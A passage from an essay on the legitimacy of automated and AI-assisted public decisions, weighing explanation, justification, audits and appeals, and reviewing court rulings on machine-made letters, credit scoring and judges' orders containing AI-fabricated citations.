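Here the department doesn't have to choose, since the formula and a reason for each part of it would fit on one page. A trained model is rarely so simple. Engineers often explain how it treated one person by building a simpler formula that gives similar results for very similar cases. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and Julian Savulescu explain in *Justifiability and AI* why this can mislead. A straight line can follow a curve closely near one point, but not along its whole length. Suppose the real model counts a move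 only for people with more than three jobs. A simpler formula built for Brooks would give a move 3 points, and one built for a neighbour with one job would give it none. Both figures would be right, but Brooks might wrongly conclude that a move would always count 3 points against her.

Pamuk observes that publishing every detail of the model would help experts more than claimants, and would instead have officials justify the system as a whole, including what they designed it to achieve and who gains and loses from it. When the UK government cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, it used an algorithm to predict students' grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. No student could have seen that pattern from her own grades. Once the government explained that it wanted to avoid grade inflation, the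 public could connect that aim to the results. After protests, the head of the exam regulator resigned.

Pamuk thinks the case counts against Lazar, because the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. But Lazar doesn't treat these as sufficient. He also requires that power serve justified ends, and that citizens be able to find and object to the value judgements in a system's design. The case is a better argument against relying only on letters to individuals. Public debate alone wouldn't be enough either, since a national debate about moving house wouldn't tell Brooks that the department had made a mistake about her address.

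### Whether it is fair to ask more of a machine

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues suggest that critics ask too much of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. When an officer explains that she refused a claim because she thought the claimant could walk 50 metres, nobody asks her what was happening in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation, in terms of something like beliefs and aims, should normally be enough for a machine. Similarly, Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

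The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that such explanations can leave out what matters most. A Boeing 737 Max operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the plane's nose down. Explaining that the system "believed" the nose was too high would leave out the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which anyone who wanted to prevent another crash needed to know about. Engineers can inspect and change a design in a way that nobody can inspect and change an officer's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we should hold machines to a higher standard by default, because we can and because we are responsible for how we build them.

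They add that some models may have no explanation in terms of beliefs. A model that recognises dogs might depend on a combination of pixel values that doesn't correspond to anything people have a word for.

The point about design is convincing, but it supports a duty to find out what the department can with reasonable effort, for instance by rerunning files, rather than a ban on everything that remains unexplained. If the engineers have run every sensible test and still can't explain some of the scores, the fact that officers can't fully explain their own decisions becomes relevant again.

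Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends a higher standard for a different reason. Even if models are as transparent as people, the hidden part of human decision-making is fairly stable, safe and similar from one person to the next, whereas models vary more, change faster and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. An inspector might know that officers tend to distrust people with criminal records and check for that, but she would be less likely to check whether a page jammed in a scanner had lowered Pritchard's score by 11 points. Calling human judgment "safe" is generous, though, because a prejudice that most officers share may be easier to predict, but it also leaves a claimant without a fairer officer to turn to.

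### Justifying a system without explaining it

Babic and colleagues propose that AI systems should be justifiable instead of explainable, meaning that there should be an acceptable moral reason for the way their use distributes benefits and harms. They compare this to an appeal in an American court, where the judges generally assess the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and don't try to find out what really persuaded her.

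They also argue that even a perfect explanation of a system can give people no reason to trust it. One of their examples is a system for allocating donated kidneys that is simple and fair, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept this system, even though everyone can understand it. In another example, Tom is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the other 50 to black patients in their twenties who are in good health. An account of the model's calculations wouldn't answer Tom's complaint, because he wants to know why the first 50 patients should be ahead of him.

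This seems right about what Tom wants. But a department can't justify a factor it doesn't know about, so somebody has to discover that Brooks's move counted before anyone can defend counting it. Justifiability therefore reduces how much the department has to explain, but doesn't remove the need for explanation.

The comparison with appeal courts also holds only if the trial judge gave reasons at the time. If the department looks for a justification only after using the model to refuse somebody, it can choose whichever one looks best. Suppose it tells Brooks that it was right to refuse her because she ignored a letter. She spends a week finding proof that she replied, but her score is still 11 because the model never took letters into account. Lazar makes a related objection, that a good reason for an outcome doesn't establish how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to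 do so.

Justifiability works better for Pritchard's claim, because she and the department can set the score aside and argue about how far she can walk. Brooks can't set her score aside, because under the department's rule, reaching 10 points itself disqualifies her.

### Audits and appeals

Instead of giving reasons, the department could let independent experts test the model. A good audit could largely serve Lazar's purposes, which mainly require citizens to know whether the department is keeping to its standards. Auditors who report to Parliament could also examine details that would help people cheat if the department published them.

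An audit does less for an individual. Vredenburgh describes how American regulators treat it as a warning sign of hiring discrimination if one group's success rate falls below about 80% of the most successful group's. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, and the firm has to justify its method. Regulators use the statistics to decide when to demand reasons, so the statistics don't replace the reasons. The statistics also wouldn't reveal that the department had recorded one false address for Brooks.

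Auditors can disagree, too. Pamuk discusses Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a model to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. One evaluation found no significant racial bias, but other researchers found racial disparities in the model's predictions and concluded that staff had reduced them by not trusting the model. Most parents have no way to settle that dispute. Pamuk thinks the county's officials should also have defended their goals and trade-offs in public.

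Appeals help individuals more, especially if the tribunal decides the whole case again. A tribunal that only checked whether the department had added up Brooks's points correctly would help her much less.

People also have to decide to appeal. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation can't overturn a refusal without an appeal process, but that the process is little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. If the department wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 150 of them appeal, even a tribunal that decides every appeal correctly leaves 850 without the money.

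Abiri suggests that institutions that can't explain every decision could instead publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a second look. Abiri is concerned with whether people recognise power as rightful, and a plausible letter might achieve that as well as a true one, but Brooks's account requires the letter to be true. A language model's stated reasons may not be those that produced the result, so somebody would have to check the letter against the score. If an officer instead made a fresh decision on every claim the model would refuse, the letter could give the officer's own reasons, and the claimant could respond to them.

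### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Most patients would choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar replies that researchers can test treatments in trials and doctors usually want what their patients want, while the use of power often lacks these features. A benefits department, for example, saves money whenever it refuses a claim.

The public seems to share the patients' priorities. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In two of the studies, participants from representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom rated how important it was for various AI systems to be understandable, even if they performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings averaged 3.70 in the American sample and 3.68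 in the British one. They were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes than for low-stakes uses. In an earlier study, it made no significant difference whether the system made the decision or only advised a person.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the system was allocating, such as vaccines. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were higher or the resource was scarcer. But when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation, they put accuracy first, especially when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. These findings are consistent, because someone with more to lose has more reason to want both. Citizens' juries that discussed the same trade-off found explanations less important in health care than in other fields, so a general preference for accuracy might not carry over to decisions about benefits.

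Nussberger and colleagues published their results just before chatbots became widely used, so their participants had little experience with systems that offer an explanation for almost anything. People might now value explanations more because they are used to getting them, or less because they have learned that a fluent explanation can be wrong.

A more understandable system isn't always less accurate, as Nussberger and colleagues note. Even when it is, people may be able to correct more of its mistakes. Suppose a points formula wrongly refuses 150 people, and an opaque model would wrongly refuse only 100. Because they can see the formula, 60 of the 150 spot the mistake and get their money. Only five of the 100 refused by the opaque model do the same, because the others can't tell what went wrong. The formula then leaves 90 people wrongly refused, compared with 95 for the more accurate model.

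## What courts have required of decisions made or written by AI

A court may require less explanation than a department morally owes Joan Pritchard, or a different kind of explanation. Judges have had few chances to rule on decisions that an AI system made alone. Most cases so far concern simpler software, or human judges who seem to have relied on a chatbot. But courts have had to rule on whether a decision exists if nobody made up their mind, what an automated refusal has to explain, and what happens to an order whose reasons were invented.

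### A letter nobody had read

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1,157,000, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official discussed the debt with both men, then entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including estimated interest, by the end of January, about $318,000 less than the full debt. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest.

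The official had never read the letter. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest, and he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got into it. He also thought, wrongly, that he had no power to cancel so large a sum.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter naturally meant but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed, so there was no decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair and that people might worry about relying on official letters, but they thought such cases would be rare.

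The third judge, Duncan Kerr, doubted that. Government departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk, he wrote, and the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the result as a decision. If the official had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing the typist's mistake, the tax office could not have disowned it by pointing to what he had meant to say. But Kerr accepted that people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no power over tax.

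The majority's test resembles the understanding condition but requires much less. An authorised person must have reached a conclusion, however poorly that person understood the reasons for it. An official who completely misunderstands the law still makes a decision if he reaches a conclusion and announces it, and so does one who glances at a computer's draft and agrees with it.

The majority's reasoning could also hurt the people it seems to protect. Suppose an Australian department sent Pritchard's refusal without anybody opening her file, and no statute covered such letters. On that reasoning, nobody would have decided her claim. The refusal wouldn't bind her, but she still wouldn't have the money, and she might have no decision to appeal. If the letter had awarded her the benefit instead, the department might be able to reverse the award after she had spent the first payments.

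Kerr's approach seems better for automated decisions. If a software fault cancelled 10,000 people's debts overnight, the government would not necessarily be bound by the result, because a court can accept that a decision exists and still find it invalid. The tax office could have argued that the official's mistake made his decision invalid, but it chose not to. That argument would at least have put the mistake before the court, instead of letting the office rely on the fact that its official hadn't read his own letter.

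A legislature can avoid the problem by passing a law that lets computer programs make decisions. As Kerr noted, Australia had already done this in its Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decisions count as the agency's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does much the same for benefits. A change to Australian privacy law, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will instead require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. Pritchard could then learn that a model had scored her, but the change doesn't settle whether the score was a decision.

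### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European courts have said more about explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a ten-euro-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had suggested that CK couldn't afford it. CK asked for an explanation. The EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but lawyers had argued for years about how much this required.

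In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to produce the credit profile. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

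The words "actually applied" matter most here because they require the reasons that produced the decision. If EU law governed Pritchard's claim, the department could not satisfy this duty with its letter about the clinic walk, which had no effect on her score. It could satisfy it by telling her how much the remark about driving to work had lowered her score. That would be far more useful to her than the letter she got, though, like Leah Brooks, she might never hear about the other factors. The court also did not require the company to justify the factors. A firm could truthfully explain that it marks people down for their postcode, and other laws would have to determine whether it may do so.

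Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were trade secrets. The court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Lazar's suggestion that a body could explain a sensitive system to elected representatives in private works on the same principle.

The GDPR requires more than an explanation. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. The EU therefore treats authorisation and safeguards for the person affected as separate requirements, and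 even an accurate system has to meet both.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. European data-protection authorities had also advised that a token human check doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

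The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, closes more of the gap by giving people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems.

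### Immunity for a judge who may have used AI

A man with a case in a Nevada state court accused the judge of relying wholly on AI to write a ruling, "without any discretionary human thought", and sued her in federal court. American judges are immune from civil claims over their judicial acts, but he argued that a ruling with no human thought behind it wasn't a judicial act. His argument is close to the Australian majority's view that there is no decision without a mental process.

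The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the claim in August 2026. In the reasoning Volokh quotes in Reason, issuing the ruling was a judicial act because judges normally issue rulings and the dispute concerned a case before that judge. Much like Kerr, Navarro considered the kind of act and the office of the person who performed it, rather than the judge's thinking. She did not find that the state judge had used AI, but held that the claim would fail even if the accusation were true.

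The ruling doesn't show that a judge may hand a case to a machine, or that an order produced that way is valid. The same immunity protects judges who rule maliciously, but it doesn't make their rulings sound. Immunity exists because judges could hardly do their work if every disappointed litigant could sue them for damages. As Volokh points out, the man could still raise his objection in a state appeal, and the state could still discipline the judge.

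An appeal in Mississippi shows how different the outcome can be when the challenge is to the order itself. In July 2025, the federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). One of the supposed plaintiffs was the Mississippi Library Association (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, and that the draft had skipped his chambers' usual review. He replaced the order, but the corrected version still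 cited a case that didn't exist. He later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law for longer.

In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, threw out the injunction and ordered that another judge take over the case. It thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the fabrications were not his only mistakes. It did not penalize him, and it left the new judge to decide whether the state law was constitutional.

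### When the cited cases do not exist

Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the Fifth Circuit judges asked during the argument whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. That question is about operative reasons, and reading the order more closely can't settle it. A judge might have made up his mind before the clerk opened Perplexity, or he might have found the invented evidence decisive, and the written order could be the same in both cases.

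In July 2026, India's Supreme Court held that a ruling that relies on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome. Even "an iota" of such material is enough to void the ruling. This gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, and nobody has to guess whether the fake precedents influenced them. But the winning party can suffer for a mistake that may have changed nothing. A tenant with an overwhelming case could lose her judgment, and wait another year for a new one, because the judge cited one invented case alongside nine real ones.

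A South African appeal from the same month shows the harm that could result. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay, and later ruled that his order should apply while the father appealed. The lawyers found 11 citation errors in the second judgment. Some were wrong references, and others were quotations that combined text from different cases. One case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist. The lawyers agreed that the errors had not come from the barrister who had appeared before the judge.

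In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), all three appeal judges left the children where they were. Both sides had accepted that the errors didn't make the order void. Two of the judges thought the order was right and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the fictitious case, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself.

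Opperman said the errors mattered because South Africa's constitution entitles people to have a court decide their disputes by applying the law, and invented cases are not law. She also said that other people must be able to look up the law and check it, and that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that the acting judge had violated the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court, and had breached the oath of office by handing the decision to a robot.

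These remarks don't bind later courts, since only one judge made them and the outcome didn't depend on them. Her point about verifiability is a good objection to invented citations, but it doesn't apply to an AI-written judgment whose citations are all real and accurate. Her objection to a machine as the decider would still apply to that judgment, because it rests on the oath and on the right to be heard by a court. That objection is about whom the constitution has authorised to judge, so a system would fail her test however well it understood family law.

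Opperman's approach to the appeal was more practical than India's rule. She applied the real law to the facts herself instead of asking whether the fake material had swayed the acting judge. The father then had a ruling based on law that he could check, and the children did not have to change schools mid-year because of a bad citation. This approach works only if the appeal judges have the evidence and time to decide the case again, and if somebody can afford to bring the appeal.

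Opperman also searched for reported cases from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had delegated the reasoning or the outcome to AI, and found none. She reports that British guidance lets judges use AI to summarise material or help with drafting, as long as they check its output and take personal responsibility for everything they issue. Guidelines for Quebec's courts also reserve judging for judges. Such rules depend on people being able to tell where help with drafting ends and judging begins.

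### Whether a judge has to write the reasons

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that AI may support a judicial decision but not replace the human reasoning behind it. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises his view that giving reasons is part of what makes an act judicial, not just a way to make it transparent. On this view, a court can bind the parties only if there is a justification, specific to their case, that a human judge "has authored and can defend". De Oliveira thinks that even an accurate AI system can't supply that justification, because it produces correlations. This is a version of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument and has the same weak point.

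In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of De Oliveira's examples, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a defendant's COMPAS risk score when sentencing, but not to let the score determine the sentence. The distinction is sensible, but a judge can appear to follow it by writing that the score was only one factor, and the defendant has no easy way to check whether that is true.

Writing the reasons is also different from being able to defend them. Judges have long issued opinions that their clerks drafted. A column in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, argues that every objection to AI in the courthouse applies equally to clerks and staff attorneys. The law professor Lawrence Lessig has made a similar point about writing in general. In a passage from *Against AI-shaming* (2026), reproduced in Willison's *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026), he observes that important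 people constantly put their names to what their staff have written, and that everyone knows it. He argues that if we shame ordinary people for using AI, we should shame the powerful for using staff. In December, Lessig took up the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026).

The comparison with staff is a strong objection to De Oliveira's word "authored". If a judge may sign a clerk's draft after checking it against the file, the same check would seem to be enough for a model's draft. But the comparison concerns who gets credit for the words. It doesn't show that a judge may leave the decision to her staff, and few people think she may. A judge who decides that the tenant should win, has a model write ten pages explaining why, and checks every page could satisfy Lessig and most of De Oliveira's requirement.

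Clerks also differ from models in ways that affect how much checking a draft needs. A judge can ask a clerk which case was most troubling and expect an answer based on what the clerk read, and a clerk who makes up a plaintiff risks losing a career. In Wingate's chambers, however, the clerk used the AI tool, so the judge was relying on a person who was relying on a machine. The clerk's involvement didn't help, because the judge and the clerk each seem to have left the checking to someone else.

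Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the result they favoured looks worse once they try to justify it. A judge who leaves the drafting to a model may never run into this difficulty, because the model can write a fluent opinion for either side. Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that AI will make opinions easier to produce and more common, but often less deliberative. Re also expects judges to use AI to make their rulings more persuasive, and the public to become more cynical in response. If these predictions are right, a well-written opinion will be weaker evidence that anybody thought hard about the case.

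### What a signature adds

The law attaches little importance to the signature itself. The letter to Pintarich carried a Deputy Commissioner's name but no signature, and the trial judge held that this made no difference. Wingate signed his first order, and it had legal force even though part of it was made up.

A signature shows that an office with the right to decide has adopted the document, and it identifies who must answer for it. Both are useful even when the signer did none of the reasoning. The Fifth Circuit could take the case away from Wingate, a remedy that would have been useless against Perplexity. In benefits cases, a named officer gives the claimant someone to write to and the tribunal someone to summon.

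Whether a signature shows that the signer thought about the case depends on her working conditions, although people often assume that it does. An officer who signs 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, which is barely enough time to read the letter, let alone the medical reports. Her signature is therefore poor evidence that Pritchard can walk 50 metres.

Even a careful officer may be following the draft more than she realises. A department could test this by randomly assigning similar files to officers who see the model's draft first and officers who don't. If officers refused 30% of claims when they started from the file and 45% when they started from a draft refusal, the draft would be changing the outcome of about 15 claims in every 100, even though an officer had read and signed every letter. Under the Australian majority's test, each of those officers would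 have reached a conclusion. In Europe, some of those letters might count as automated decisions if the officers drew strongly enough on the model.

An officer can make the model's reasoning her own only if she sees the evidence, is free to disagree without having to justify doing so, and can explain the refusal without referring to the draft. If she can tell Pritchard why one walk in a clinic outweighs the doctor's letter, it matters much less whether the argument began with her or the model. If she can say only that the draft looked reasonable, her signature just identifies someone to hold accountable.

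### What the law enforces and what it assumes

Of the four conditions, courts enforce authorisation most strictly. Kerr and the majority in Pintarich's case disagreed about whether a decision requires a mental process, but neither would have let an official without authority over tax cancel a tax debt. Navarro's ruling on immunity depended on the office the state judge held, and so did Opperman's objection to a robot judge.

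The law protects access to reasons less evenly. CK had a right to know the principles that the credit agency actually applied, while American juries can convict without giving any reasons. When a court must give reasons, the losing side can usually check them but can't find out whether the court actually relied on them.

The courts mostly considered reliability one case at a time. An appeal court can correct a wrong result, and two of the South African judges upheld the acting judge's order because they thought it was right, despite his citations. None of these courts asked how often the decider was right in general, and nothing in their rulings suggests that a department would have a right to decide because its model was 99% accurate.

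The law mostly assumes that officials understand their decisions. Courts don't test an official's knowledge of disability before they enforce her refusal of a claim. They rely on her training, and on the fact that someone who can write a sensible letter about a claim has usually understood it. That was a fair assumption when only people could write such letters. Now an officer can send out a page of good reasoning that nobody at the department has thought through, and courts won't detect this if the rule they apply requires only that she reached a conclusion.

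Legal validity can also change without any change in how a department treats people. Suppose a legislature passed a law that every output of a department's computers counts as the minister's decision. A refusal that would have been void before the law could now be valid, even though the same model still deducts points from people who drive to work. The law would provide some democratic authorisation, but Pritchard's objections to the reason for her refusal would be as strong as before.

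A document can also have moral force that a court won't recognise. Pintarich borrowed money to do what the tax office's letter asked. When the appeal judges raised the possibility that the letter was a contract, or that it would be unjust to let the office go back on it, his lawyers tried to add both arguments. The court refused because they had not raised them at the trial, where the tax office might have called different evidence if they had. The court ruled on whether the letter was a decision and did not rule on whether the office should have kept its word.
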